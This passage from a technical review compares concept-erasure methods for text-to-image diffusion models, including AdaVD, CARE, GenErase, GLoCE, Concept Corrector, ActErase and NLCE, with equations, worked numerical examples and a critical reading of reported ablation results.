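AdaVD lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.51 to 20.28 when erasing it. The FID for Mickey, the related concept most at risk, was 5.72 with AdaVD, 33.06 with SPM and 118.01 with MACE. MACE removed Snoopy almost as well, so AdaVD's advantage over MACE is in preserving other concepts.

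The threshold probably accounts for much of this advantage. Wang and colleagues used the same random seed before and after the edit, so if no token is close to the target, the model produces the same image as before. The CLIP scores show that the images match the word "Snoopy" less well on average, but they don't show how many images still contain a recognisable Snoopy.

Adding targets did little damage. Going from one target to three raised Pikachu's FID by about one point and made Snoopy's removal slightly stronger. For longer lists of up to 40 characters, celebrities and artists, Wang and colleagues show only example pictures, in which retained concepts look almost unchanged apart from details such as Pooh Bear's hands and mouth.

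### Why a projection can remove a concept

AdaVD assumes that a concept occupies a limited set of directions in the values. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on the weights. A cross-attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel. In each head, the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it form the output-value circuit, a fixed linear map from token embeddings to image features. Because the map is fixed, researchers can analyse it without generating an image.

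Bae and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each head's circuit. They then compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", averaging the token embeddings of each prompt into one vector. For each singular direction $u_i$, with singular value $\sigma_i$, they calculated how much the concept changes the output:

$$\Delta_i = \sigma_i\,\big(u_i^{\top}c_{\text{concept}} - u_i^{\top}c_{\text{base}}\big)$$

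They ranked the directions from all heads by the size of this change and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15% to 20% eliminated the concept, while removing more than 30% could degrade the whole image. When they kept only the selected directions, the model produced Van Gogh's patterns without a scene, and glowing outlines for neon light. For nudity it still drew complete human figures, so those directions also contain much that isn't specific to nudity.

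These interventions are good evidence that a linear edit to the values can remove a concept. They are also consistent with AdaVD's use of a single direction per target, even though 15% to 20% of the singular directions is a large share. The singular directions come from the weights and needn't line up with any concept, so one concept direction can spread over many of them.

However, the selected directions don't contain the whole concept. Setting the top 20% to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the attack success rate for nudity from 69.8% to 18.5% on the P4D prompts, but only from 97.9% to 41.1% on the hardest set of Ring-A-Bell prompts.

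Bae and colleagues also found that different concepts share some directions, with a visible overlap between Van Gogh and Monet. Erasing everything associated with one painter could therefore damage the other's style.

### CARE: protecting shared structure

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, object that AdaVD subtracts the whole direction of a concept's value, which removes features shared with other concepts along with the concept's identity. For example, the value for "Snoopy" contains both Snoopy's identity and features common to many cartoon characters, and a celebrity's value contains features common to all faces.

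Their method, CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure), records the values of a few retained concepts, called anchors. With $M$ anchors as the rows of a matrix $B$, it replaces the target direction $t$ with

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

and subtracts the projection on $d$:

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d^{\top}v}{d^{\top}d}\,d$$

The matrix $B^{\top}B/M$ is large in directions where the anchors have large components. Its inverse shrinks components in those directions, so $d$ mainly contains what distinguishes the target from the anchors.

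Suppose the first coordinate of a value represents cartoon style and the second represents Snoopy's identity. Snoopy's value is $(1,1)$, and every anchor's value is $(1,0)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the new direction is $(0.67,2)$, which points mostly towards identity. At $\delta=1$, the two directions give:

| Original value | Subtracting along $t$ | Subtracting along $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0.6,-0.2)$ |
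| Neighbour, $(1,0)$ | $(0.5,-0.5)$ | $(0.9,-0.3)$ |

CARE removes Snoopy's identity but keeps more than half of the cartoon style, and it changes the neighbour much less.

As $\gamma$ grows, the anchors matter less and CARE turns into AdaVD's plain projection. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes orthogonal to all the anchors, and Upman and colleagues prove that in this limit any value in the anchors' span stays exactly the same. The proof doesn't cover the settings they use, 0.2 for styles and 0.5 for characters, and very small values prevented removal. They describe $\gamma$ as a continuous control, but its effect on removal was fairly abrupt. When they tried to erase Bruce Lee, the CLIP score stayed near 30 at $\gamma=0.10$, about the same as without an edit, then dropped to 17.2 at $\gamma=0.20$ and barely changed as $\gamma$ rose to 1.0.

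The method also worked well with six anchors that didn't overlap with the target or the test concepts, but anchors closely related to the target made both removal and preservation worse. Upman and colleagues explain the weaker removal: the protected directions then include the target's own identity. That doesn't explain the worse preservation, since related anchors should have captured the shared structure best.

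CARE's cartoon results look better than AdaVD's at first. Erasing Snoopy brought its CLIP score down to 19.42, and FID fell for all five retained concepts. But an appendix to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* also lists the CLIP scores for those concepts, which should stay close to the unmodified model's:

| Retained concept | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE | CLIP, unmodified | CLIP, AdaVD | CLIP, CARE |
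|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 5.72 | 4.43 | 26.50 | 26.53 | 23.92 |
| SpongeBob | 8.56 | 7.42 | 27.30 | 27.25 | 22.74 |
| Pikachu | 5.79 | 4.74 | 27.41 | 27.40 | 25.86 |
| Dog | 2.32 | 1.95 | 24.27 | 24.27 | 24.24 |
| Legislator | 6.07 | 5.32 | 23.73 | 23.77 | 22.14 |

SpongeBob's CLIP score falls by 4.6 points, about half the drop when CARE targets SpongeBob. Images this close to the originals are unlikely to match their prompts so much less well. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, SpongeBob had almost the same FID, 7.47, but a normal CLIP score of 27.24. The low scores may be a mistake. If they are correct, CARE damages neighbouring characters more than AdaVD does.

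CARE was also worse than AdaVD at removing Mickey together with other characters. With two targets, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55 for CARE and 19.93 for AdaVD. With three, it was 22.56 for CARE and 19.73 for AdaVD.

It is also unclear how much of AdaVD's remaining damage comes from shared structure. CARE keeps AdaVD's shift factor, which depends on similarity to the original target direction. The neighbour in the worked example has a cosine of 0.71 with Snoopy, so a threshold of 0.93 would protect it whichever direction the method used. The objection therefore applies only to tokens close to the threshold. AdaVD's results don't follow the expected pattern either. Erasing Snoopy changed pictures of legislators slightly more than pictures of Mickey, and pictures of dogs least.

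The new direction may matter more for prompts that name the target. CARE's images for Snoopy prompts stayed closer to the originals than AdaVD's (FID 109 against 120), even though they matched "Snoopy" less well. This is consistent with CARE removing the character's identity and keeping more of the rest.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, make the same objection to AdaVD and use a stricter remedy. Their method, PARSE, removes from the target's directions everything that lies in the span of the retained concepts, as CARE does in the limit of small $\gamma$. When they erased "garbage truck", adding this step to the rest of PARSE improved FID on ordinary captions from 14.55 to 14.42, against 14.23 for the unmodified model. The gain is small, but FID was already close to the unmodified model's without this step. PARSE treats about 40,000 vocabulary tokens as retained.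 That many vectors would normally span the whole space and leave nothing to erase, so in practice PARSE can protect only some of their directions. Saha and colleagues also found that AdaVD removed garbage trucks completely for direct prompts but not when an attack searched for another embedding that produced them.

### GenErase: replacing what the projection removes

AdaVD and CARE subtract the target concept without specifying a replacement. *GenErase* (Vardhana and Biswas, CVPR 2026) also edits the values but adds a neutral replacement. In the paper's examples, Tom Cruise becomes a generic man while the other people in the scene stay recognisable. The method also protects a subspace of retained concepts and uses a hard gate to apply the edit only where a value is strongly aligned with the target.

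To choose the replacement, GenErase compares candidates such as "a man", "a person" and "someone". For the value $a_j$ of a candidate at token position $j$, it removes the part along the target direction $u_j$ and the part in the protected subspace, whose projection matrix is $P_j$. It then averages the squared length of what remains over all $J$ positions:

$$E = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big\lVert (I-P_j)(I-u_ju_j^{\top})\,a_j\big\rVert^2$$

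The candidate with the highest $E$ keeps the most content after these removals. The supplement to *GenErase* (2026) reports only marginal differences between candidates, so the choice seems to matter little.

GenErase's main advantage over AdaVD is in removing concepts that a prompt paraphrases instead of naming. The two methods had nearly the same CLIP scores on prompts naming Melania Trump, but on prompts describing her as Donald Trump's wife, GenErase scored 23.89 and AdaVD 25.17 (lower is better). AdaVD preserved other content better, with an FID on non-target images of 21.2 against GenErase's 27.7 when the target was "dog", and 5.3 against 6.3 when it was "spectacles".

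The gate has a much larger effect on preservation. Without it, GenErase removed its targets about equally well, but FID on non-target images rose from 6.3 to 19.1 for spectacles and from 12.3 to 21.4 for aubergines. The protected subspace was still in place but couldn't prevent this damage by itself. AdaVD's shift factor already works almost like a hard gate, rising from 5% to 95% of its maximum between cosines of 0.90 and 0.96. This may be why GenErase's extra protection brings no visible gain over AdaVD.

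## GLoCE, Concept Corrector and ActErase: changing only the affected part

AdaVD, CARE and GenErase edit the information that passes from the prompt into the picture. This can alter the wrong person when a prompt names two people and only one should be removed. Suppose the target is Bruce Willis and a user asks for "An image capturing Megan Fox and Bruce Willis at a public event". The tokens after his name also carry traces of it, so editing them can change her face too.

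Localised removal aims to change only the part of the picture that shows the target. If the target is a man pictured with a woman, his face should become someone else's, while her face and the background stay the same. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) introduced the term and a method called GLoCE. Like Concept Corrector and ActErase, GLoCE edits features inside the U-Net and leaves the prompt unchanged.

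### GLoCE: replacing features at one image position

GLoCE adds a small module to the outputs of layers in the U-Net. The module takes the feature vector $X$ at one image position and returns

$$f(X) = (1-s(X))\,X + s(X)\,(PX+b)$$

The gate $s(X)$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the module leaves the feature unchanged, and at 1 it replaces the feature with $PX+b$.

Lee and colleagues found $P$ and $b$ by adapting LEACE, a formula for removing a concept from a language model's internal features. LEACE makes the smallest linear change that removes the correlation between the features and the concept. GLoCE also removes this correlation, but it moves the features towards a replacement, called the mapping concept, as well.

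The model first generates a few images of the target and of the mapping concept. Let $\mu_{\text{tar}}$ and $\mu_{\text{map}}$ be their average features. Singular value decomposition then gives the strongest directions in which each set of features varies, and these form the columns of $V_{\text{tar}}$ and $V_{\text{map}}$. The solution needs no gradients:

$$P = \eta\,V_{\text{map}}V_{\text{map}}^{\top}\big(I - V_{\text{tar}}V_{\text{tar}}^{\top}\big), \qquad b = \eta\,\mu_{\text{map}} - P\mu_{\text{tar}}$$

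Together they give $PX + b = \eta\,\mu_{\text{map}} + P(X-\mu_{\text{tar}})$. The module subtracts the target's average, removes the component along the target's main directions, keeps only the part of the remainder along the mapping concept's directions, and adds the mapping concept's average. The factor $\eta$ sets the strength of the replacement.

For celebrities, Lee and colleagues use 16 target directions and only two mapping directions. Every fully replaced position therefore receives nearly the same vector (the mapping average plus some variation in two directions), which can retain very little of the original face.

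The choice of mapping concept is awkward for a method meant to protect people's likenesses, because the new face is built from the features of three other real people. Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT list 500 celebrities and used the three whose names were least similar to the target's. Mapping to "a person", the more natural choice, left the target recognisable in 9.7% of images, compared with 1.2% for the three celebrities. A single dissimilar celebrity worked about as well as three, but the model might then draw that celebrity.

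### When GLoCE's gate opens

The gate measures how far a feature extends in a direction typical of the target:

$$s(X) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big(\lVert V^{\top}(X-\beta)\rVert^2 - \gamma\big)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The vector $\beta$ is the average feature for a general description, such as "a celebrity". Subtracting it from the target's features leaves what sets the target apart from celebrities in general, and $V$ is the strongest direction in that remainder.

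The threshold $\gamma$ comes from anchors, the three celebrities on the list whose names are most similar to the target's. For each set of anchor features, the method takes the maximum of $\lVert V^{\top}(X-\beta)\rVert^2$ over all image positions, because a face fills only part of the picture. The threshold is the mean of these maxima plus $\tau_1$ times their variance, with $\tau_1 = 2.5$. If the maxima have a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.4, the threshold is 5, so a position on Willis's face with a value of 7 opens the gate and one on Fox's face with a value of 3 does not. Using the variance makes the margin depend on the scale of the features, so the same $\tau_1$ can be stricter in one layer than in another.

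The gate acts almost like an on-off switch. With the published settings, $\alpha$ is about 1,840, so the gate goes from 1% to 99% open within a band 0.005 wide. With a band 100 times wider, the method was worse at both removing targets and preserving other people.

To remove several targets, GLoCE computes a separate module for each one. At each position, it applies only the module whose gate is most open, which avoids subtracting shared features twice.

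GLoCE needs little preparation. Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that three images each of the target, mapping, anchor and general concepts are enough to remove a celebrity, and that the whole procedure takes two minutes on an A6000 graphics card. The module adds about 100,000 parameters per target, or 0.011% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's total.

### What GLoCE's parts contribute

Lee and colleagues removed 50 celebrities and then generated 600 images from prompts that each named one of them and one retained celebrity.

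| Version | Targets recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Full GLoCE | 1.2% | 95.2% |
| Without the gate | 0.7% | 74.8% |
| Without $b$ | 6.7% | 93.5% |
| Without $V_{\text{tar}}$ | 2.2% | 95.3% |
| Without $V_{\text{map}}$ | 3.0% | 94.7% |
| Without $V_{\text{tar}}$ and $V_{\text{map}}$ | 3.0% | 95.7% |
| Looser gate ($\tau_1 = 0.5$) | 1.7% | 80.2% |
| Stricter gate ($\tau_1 = 5$) | 6.5% | 97.8% |

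The gate accounts for most of the preservation. Without it, the share of retained people who were recognisable fell by 20 percentage points, while removal hardly improved. The matrices have little effect on removal, despite their prominence in the derivation. Leaving out both raised the targets' survival by only 1.8 percentage points, or 11 images, so most of the removal seems to come from moving features to the mapping concept's average.

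The gate also depends on its comparison concepts. The share of retained people recognised fell to 87.8% when Lee and colleagues replaced "a celebrity" with an empty prompt, and to 90.5% when they used dissimilar anchors. More directions in $V$ made removal worse. With 16 instead of one, 14.8% of the targets remained, because the anchors' values also rose and raised the threshold.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of values for $\eta$. The main text has 1.0 for celebrities and 5.0 for explicit content, while a table in the appendix has 0.3 and 0.5. The ablations match the main text.

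### Concept Corrector: checking the picture halfway

GLoCE's gate tests the model's internal features, whereas *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks the picture itself. At any step, the decoder can turn the sampler's estimate of the clean latent into an ordinary image. Body shapes and birds are recognisable in this image early in sampling, and painting styles somewhat later.

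The method makes two checks in a run of 50 steps, one after 10 steps and one after 30. Each time, a vision-language model answers yes or no for every concept on a list. If all the answers are no, generation continues unchanged. If a target is present, a modified form of cross-attention, Concept Removal Attention, takes over for the remaining steps:

$$(1-M)\cdot\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V + M\cdot\text{softmax}\!\left(\alpha_t\frac{QK_n^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_n$$

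The keys $K_n$ and values $V_n$ come from a replacement text, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity or "Beds in the bedroom" for a couch. The mask $M$ selects the image positions that follow the replacement text, while the rest still follow the user's prompt.

After the first check, the mask covers the region where the target seems to be. The program computes how strongly each image position attends to the end token of the target's name and sets the mask to 1 where this attention is at least average. It takes the name from the list, so the user's prompt needn't mention the target. After the second check, the mask is 1 everywhere, because little time remains and the remaining problem may be a style that covers the whole picture.

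The factor $\alpha_t$ is below 1 for most of the process, which weakens the start token. Otherwise, the start token absorbs most of the attention when the picture has little in common with the replacement text. If the start token has a score of 8 and the other 76 tokens have scores of 0, the start token gets 98% of the attention. Halving all the scores reduces this to 42% and gives the replacement text much more influence.

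Meng and colleagues tested these choices on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with two images for each of 100 I2P prompts that reliably produce nudity:

| Version | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 61.5% |
| Full Concept Corrector | 4.0% |
| First check only | 13.5% |
| Second check only | 40.0% |
| Without $\alpha_t$ | 14.0% |
| First mask covers the whole picture | 3.5% |
| Second mask covers only the target's region | 10.0% |
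| Negative prompt instead of the new attention | 48.5% |

The check needs to come late enough for the target to be visible but early enough to leave sufficient steps for the correction. A single check at the very start left nudity in 58.0% of images. The same negative prompt reduced nudity to 18.5% when used from the beginning, but when introduced after 10 steps it could barely change a body that was already there. This also fits the finding by Yi and colleagues that the overall shape forms in the first steps.

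The first mask helps preserve the rest of the picture but isn't needed for removal. Without it, the CLIP score for the original prompts fell from 26.5 to 20.9. The second mask matters for removal instead. Restricting it to a region raised the share of images in Monet's style from 3.5% to 16.5%, as one would expect, since a style has no definite location.

Meng and colleagues describe the method as 10.9% faster than SLD, but that figure excludes the time taken by the checks. With the checks, an image takes 8.5 seconds, compared with 4.0 for SLD. Small specialised detectors reduce the total to 4.3 seconds. However, the test of these detectors also used them to score the finished images, so their mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

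### ActErase: storing harmless activations

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) works out in advance which internal values, or activations, to replace, and has neither a gate nor a detector that runs during generation. (A different Sun wrote *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*.) It edits the feed-forward layers, which process the features at each image position separately, after attention has combined information from different positions and from the prompt.

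GPT-4 first writes ten captions containing the target concept and then a harmless version of each. The model runs on both. At each layer, the program scores how important each activation is for the harmless prompt ($I_s$) and for the target prompt ($I_t$), using a formula from Wanda, a method for pruning language models. It then marks activations with the mask

$$M = (I_s \ge \tau) \wedge (I_s < I_t)$$

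The symbol $\wedge$ means that both conditions must hold. The program also averages the harmless prompt's activations over all denoising steps and stores the result as $x_{\text{avg}}$. When the model later makes an image, each layer's activations $x$ become

$$x' = M\odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1-M)\odot x$$

If the mask is $(1,0,0)$, the stored values are $(2,5,1)$ and the new image produces $(9,4,3)$, the layer continues with $(2,4,3)$. The edit is local in that it changes few activations, though these needn't lie in one region of the picture.

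The main ablation varies the threshold when removing nudity. The second column gives the share of explicit images that stay explicit, and FID compares images generated from ordinary captions with real photographs.

| Version | Nudity remaining | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 17.0 | 31.4 |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 1.9% | 16.7 | 30.4 |
| $\tau = 0.02$ | 0.7% | 36.7 | 29.0 |
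| $\tau = 0.03$ | 0.4% | 55.1 | 27.6 |
| No mask | 0.0% | 84.6 | 25.8 |

According to the published formula, a higher threshold $\tau$ should select fewer activations, but Sun and colleagues report that it selects more. The results make sense if $\tau$ is the share of activations to select, starting with the highest scores. Replacing 1% would then remove most nudity, while replacing 2% would seriously damage ordinary images. Sun and colleagues use 0.01 for nudity and churches but 0.02 for artistic styles and French horns, so a new target needs some tuning.

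How the program ranks activations matters a lot. Choosing them by the relative difference between the two prompts left nudity in 16.6% of cases, compared with 1.9% for the Wanda score. When Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to the cross-attention layers, NudeNet found 206 exposed body parts, compared with 6 for the feed-forward layers and 665 for the unmodified model. They used the same settings for both kinds of layer, so cross-attention might do better with settings tuned for it.

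To remove several concepts at once, ActErase combines their masks and averages the stored values where the masks overlap. When Sun and colleagues removed several kinds of harmful content together, the model almost stopped drawing people. They suggest the combined masks covered too many of the activations the model needs to draw human figures in general.

### Missed triggers and false triggers

A mistake by GLoCE's gate mostly affects only part of the image. If the gate stays closed on part of a face, some of the target's features remain there, and if it opens on the wrong face, that person changes. But a threshold that is too high for a target can keep the gate closed everywhere. That may be why Shi and colleagues still found the target in 84% of images after using GLoCE to remove one dog breed. Locating a target can also be unreliable. *Mosaic* (2026), which derives its masks from differences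 in the model's predictions, reports that their overlap with the true region varies considerably from image to image, even for the same target.

Concept Corrector relies on a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer for the whole picture. If the detector misses the target at both checks, the image comes out as it would have without any protection. A false alarm is also harmful, because the first mask always selects some region, whether or not the target is there, and the second replaces the guidance for the entire picture. Meng and colleagues generated images for 5,000 ordinary captions that mentioned none of the targets, and the average CLIP score fell from 31.7 to 30.8. Images without an alarm don't change, so the whole drop must come from images in which the detector reported a target. Some of these may really have contained a couch, but the target list also includes vague items such as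 "unusual face".

ActErase inserts its stored values into every image, so it has no trigger that could miss the unwanted concept. This should make it harder to evade with unusual wording, but it also alters the images from every harmless prompt. After Sun and colleagues removed "cassette player", a classifier recognised the other nine objects in their test only 39% as often as before.

### Where to edit and what to keep

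Shi and colleagues object that finding the right place to edit doesn't determine which meaning to preserve there. *Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* calls this problem a "Concept Neighborhood gap", in which suppressing a target concept also weakens related ones.

Location helps with the two-person prompt because Fox and Willis occupy different parts of the picture. It doesn't help with a prompt for a single dog of a retained breed, because the dog's fur, ears and muzzle resemble the target breed's and fill the region that a gate would select. If the gate opens, GLoCE replaces almost everything there, including features that all dogs share. Its anchors can prevent this by raising the threshold, but a higher threshold also makes GLoCE more likely to miss the target breed.

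## NLCE: embedding modulation, an attention gate and hard erasure in sequence

Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure (NLCE), which Shi and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, tries to control both where to edit and which meaning to keep there. Stage 1 weakens the target in the prompt's representation while trying to keep what neighbouring concepts share with it. Stage 2 reduces attention to words that still carry the target, and Stage 3 sets internal features to zero where signs of the target remain. *Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 abstract, describes the same three stages under the name LACE.

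### How much neighbours lose

An average over all retained concepts can hide damage to the few that resemble the target. In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) therefore removed one dog breed or flower at a time and measured how often a classifier still recognised only the five classes whose pictures looked most like the target's. Their own method, FADE, uses gradient training, with one loss term for removing the target and another for preserving its neighbours. The table averages their results over three breeds and three flowers.

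| Method | Target breed recognised | Five nearest breeds recognised | Target flower recognised | Five nearest flowers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Receler | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| UCE | 0.6% | 46.2% | 1.3% | 51.5% |
| SPM | 36.5% | 77.0% | 42.5% | 85.9% |
| FADE | 0.2% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 91.5% |

Receler removes the target and nearly everything that looks like it. UCE loses about half of the similar concepts. SPM keeps most of them but often fails to remove the target. FADE's results show that a model can stop generating one breed and still generate the five most similar ones, at least after gradient training.

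UCE's losses fit its formula, which also shifts concepts that overlap with the target, even if they are on the list of retained concepts.

### Finding the neighbours

UCE relies on the user to list the concepts worth protecting. NLCE searches for them automatically:

1. Compare the target's text embedding with the embeddings of a large pool of names, such as Wikipedia titles, and keep the most similar ones.
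2. Discard abstract names, using a model that predicts how concrete a word is.
3. Discard obscure names, judged by their Wikipedia page views.
4. Generate ten images for each remaining name, average their CLIP embeddings, and rank the names by how similar this average is to the target's.

The ten highest-ranked names become the neighbours. The flower "Camellia" has sensible neighbours, including gardenia, peony and azalea, but some other concepts have unexpected ones. The neighbours of the flower "Alpine Sea Holly" include Flor de la Mar, a sixteenth-century Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, the highest point in Kansas. Those of the dog breed "Bluetick" include Leaf Hound, a British rock band, and *Dogrel*, an album by an Irish rock band.

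These entries may be less harmful than they look, because Stable Diffusion may well draw a dog when asked for a "Leaf Hound", and the name's embedding would then be about as useful as a real breed's. But each entry takes a place that a closer relative could have had. The list for "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" includes Leaf Hound and *Dogrel* along with the Labrador, but omits the golden retriever.

Thakral and colleagues search by appearance from the start. They generate images of every class on a fixed list and compare the average image features, so they don't miss a lookalike because its name is misleading. Generating images for every candidate would be impractical with a pool as large as Wikipedia, which is presumably why NLCE uses text for the first selection. The drawback is that the images in step 4 can only reorder names that the text comparison has already selected.

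### Stage 1: removing the target and giving back what neighbours share

NLCE builds one subspace from the target's text embeddings and another from those of the neighbours. Let $P_F$ and $P_N$ be the projections onto them, with directions weighted by the spectral rule from CURE. Stage 1 then uses the matrix

$$P_c = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

The term $\beta P_F$ removes the part of an embedding that lies in the target's subspace. The last term adds back the portion of that part that also lies in the neighbours' subspace. NLCE applies $P_c$ to the key and value weights in cross-attention. As with CURE, this amounts to editing every token embedding.

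The simplest case has a single direction $u$ that the target and its neighbours share completely. If the spectral weights are 1, both projections leave $u$ as it is, and therefore

$$P_c\,u = (1 - \beta + \gamma)\,u$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the component along $u$ disappears. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the main setting for flowers and dogs, it is fully restored. At $\gamma = 1.2$, which Shi and colleagues also tried, it ends up 20% larger than it was originally. Restoring it is useful if $u$ represents something all retrievers share, such as their build. But the formula doesn't distinguish shared features from distinctive ones, so if a neighbour contains the direction that identifies the target, the $\gamma$ term restores that too.

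When target and neighbour overlap only partly, the order of the two projections matters. Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, use the opposite order, $I - P_F + P_F P_N$. So do Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, whose method is called CASE. Suppose the neighbour's embedding is $(1,0)$ and the target's is $(0.8,0.6)$, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. With all weights equal to 1, the results are:

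| Edit | Target becomes | Neighbour becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection ($\gamma = 0$) | $(0,0)$ | $(0.36,-0.48)$ |
| NLCE's order | $(0.80,0)$ | $(1,-0.48)$ |
| CURE's and CASE's order | $(0.51,0.38)$ | $(1,0)$ |

The order in CURE and CASE leaves the neighbour unchanged, but it only shortens the target to 64% of its length, without changing its direction. NLCE's order turns the target into a slightly weaker version of the neighbour. The neighbour keeps its full length along its own direction but gains an unwanted perpendicular component. NLCE's order should therefore remove the target better but protect neighbours less well. These results assume that $P_c$ multiplies embeddings written as columns. If a program stores them as rows, NLCE's formula gives the result in the last line of the table.

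There is little direct evidence on which order works better. CURE's tests on objects used no retained concepts, so they don't evaluate its protective term. Moon and colleagues removed Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear one at a time and checked nine other concepts from the same category. The target appeared in 46.3% of images with CURE and 7.7% with CASE, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified model. The other concepts appeared in 58.3% of their images with CURE and 59.8% with CASE, compared with 66.3% for the unmodified model. The order can't be the main reason for CURE's weak removal, although that result would fit the example above, because CASE uses the same order and removes far more. AdaVD did better than either on these prompts, with 3.7% for the target and 66.7% for the others.

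CASE differs from CURE mainly in building its subspaces from the outputs of every cross-attention layer, recorded while the model generates images from a few prompts for each concept. CURE and NLCE use text embeddings instead. To compare the two sources, Moon and colleagues built a subspace of each kind from the same six prompts and trained a simple classifier on each to recognise the target. On new prompts with more varied wording, the classifier based on layer outputs found about five times as many of the target prompts as the one based on text embeddings. This measure ignores false alarms, and the test covered styles, characters and celebrities but no dogs or flowers. The result still suggests that Stage 1 of NLCE can miss a target that a prompt describes in unfamiliar words.

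### Stage 2: turning down attention

Stage 2 looks for traces of the concept that Stage 1 missed. It first runs the U-Net only to record attention maps, then selects the tokens whose embeddings lie close enough to the target's subspace to suggest that they still carry the concept. The threshold is 20 for objects and people, but Shi and colleagues tried values from 12 to 15 for explicit content, so it may need tuning for a new kind of target.

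If $A_j$ is the attention that an image position pays to token $j$, the gate at that position is the sum over all live tokens:

$$G = \sum_{j\ \text{live}} A_j, \qquad A_j' = (1-G)\,A_j$$

In a second pass, the U-Net uses the reduced values $A_j'$ for the live tokens. Suppose a position on the dog's head has attention values of 0.3 and 0.4 for two live tokens. The gate is then 0.7, and the two values fall to 0.09 and 0.12.

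The total attention to live tokens drops from $G$ to $G(1-G)$, which is at most 0.25. Here it drops from 0.7 to 0.21. The reduction is proportionally larger where live tokens receive more attention. If they receive only 0.1 in total, they keep 90% of it, so a faint trace of the target passes almost unchanged. This protects the background, where attention to the target's name should be low.

Yi and colleagues found that the start token usually takes more than 0.9 of the attention, so the gate's values may often be low on the target too. If the gate used raw attention values, Stage 2 would then remove less than a tenth of the live tokens' influence. But in the ablation on dogs, Stage 2 removed most of the remaining signs of the breed, which suggests that the gate reaches higher values, perhaps because the program rescales the maps first.

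### Stage 3: setting features to zero

The last stage is a hard erasure. The program enlarges the gate to the size of the feature grid in a later layer, compares it with a threshold $\tau$, and sets the features to zero wherever the gate is higher:

$$X' = (1-M)\odot X, \qquad M = \begin{cases}1 & \text{where } G > \tau\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Attention maps are often coarser than the features they control. If a map has 16 × 16 positions and the layer has 64 × 64, each gate value applies to a block of roughly 16 positions in the layer. The erased region can therefore extend into whatever is next to the target.

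Shi and colleagues take the masks from one block in the first half of the U-Net, where they found the target's location to be stable. Their pictures show the masks settling on the target as generation proceeds. The masks are less precise in the early steps, when the composition forms, so zeroing then could affect other parts of the scene.

Zeroing the target's features also gives the following layers an input unlike any they received in training. GLoCE instead replaces those features with the average for another concept, which is a more plausible input. NLCE presumably still works because the rest of the network fills in what is missing, but that ability also limits what zeroing can achieve.

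The word "guarantees", which Shi and colleagues use for this stage, is too strong. Zeroing does ensure that the selected positions pass on nothing from that one layer. The target can still return by several other routes:

- Skip connections carry features from the first half of the U-Net directly to the second, around the layers in between. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that these connections and cross-attention spread information so widely that a setting suited to image classifiers was too aggressive for a U-Net.
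- Later cross-attention layers read the prompt again, and other layers let the erased positions copy information from positions outside the mask.
- The latent still contains whatever earlier steps have drawn, and the next step starts from it.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes the last point more formally. Its proof sketch assumes that an edited model still gives weak signals of the removed concept at some steps and for some noisy latents. If the sampler also adds random noise along the way, the concept has a nonzero probability of appearing in the final image. That probability could be tiny, and the sketch does not prove that the signals survive, but zeroing features in selected places gives no reason to think they don't.

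The test results settle the matter more directly, because the target survived in some images even with all three stages switched on.

### Removing one flower or breed

The main tests use 34 types of flower from Oxford Flowers and 94 dog breeds from Stanford Dogs. Shi and colleagues generated 25 images for each class, using five prompts with five random seeds each. The unmodified model scored 100% in the ten-class tests, so any drop in the score is easy to attribute to the edit. Using only classes the model draws reliably may make the task easier, since the 26 breeds they left out probably include some that the model confuses with their closest relatives.

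The removal targets were Alpine Sea Holly and Camellia among the flowers, and Chesapeake Bay Retriever and Bluetick among the dogs. NLCE had the highest $H_o$, the harmonic mean of removal and retention, for each target. For Alpine Sea Holly its lead was negligible, at 90.15 against 89.85 for SLD. With 25 images per class, one image changes the target's accuracy by four percentage points and $H_o$ by about two, so one image could have reversed the order.

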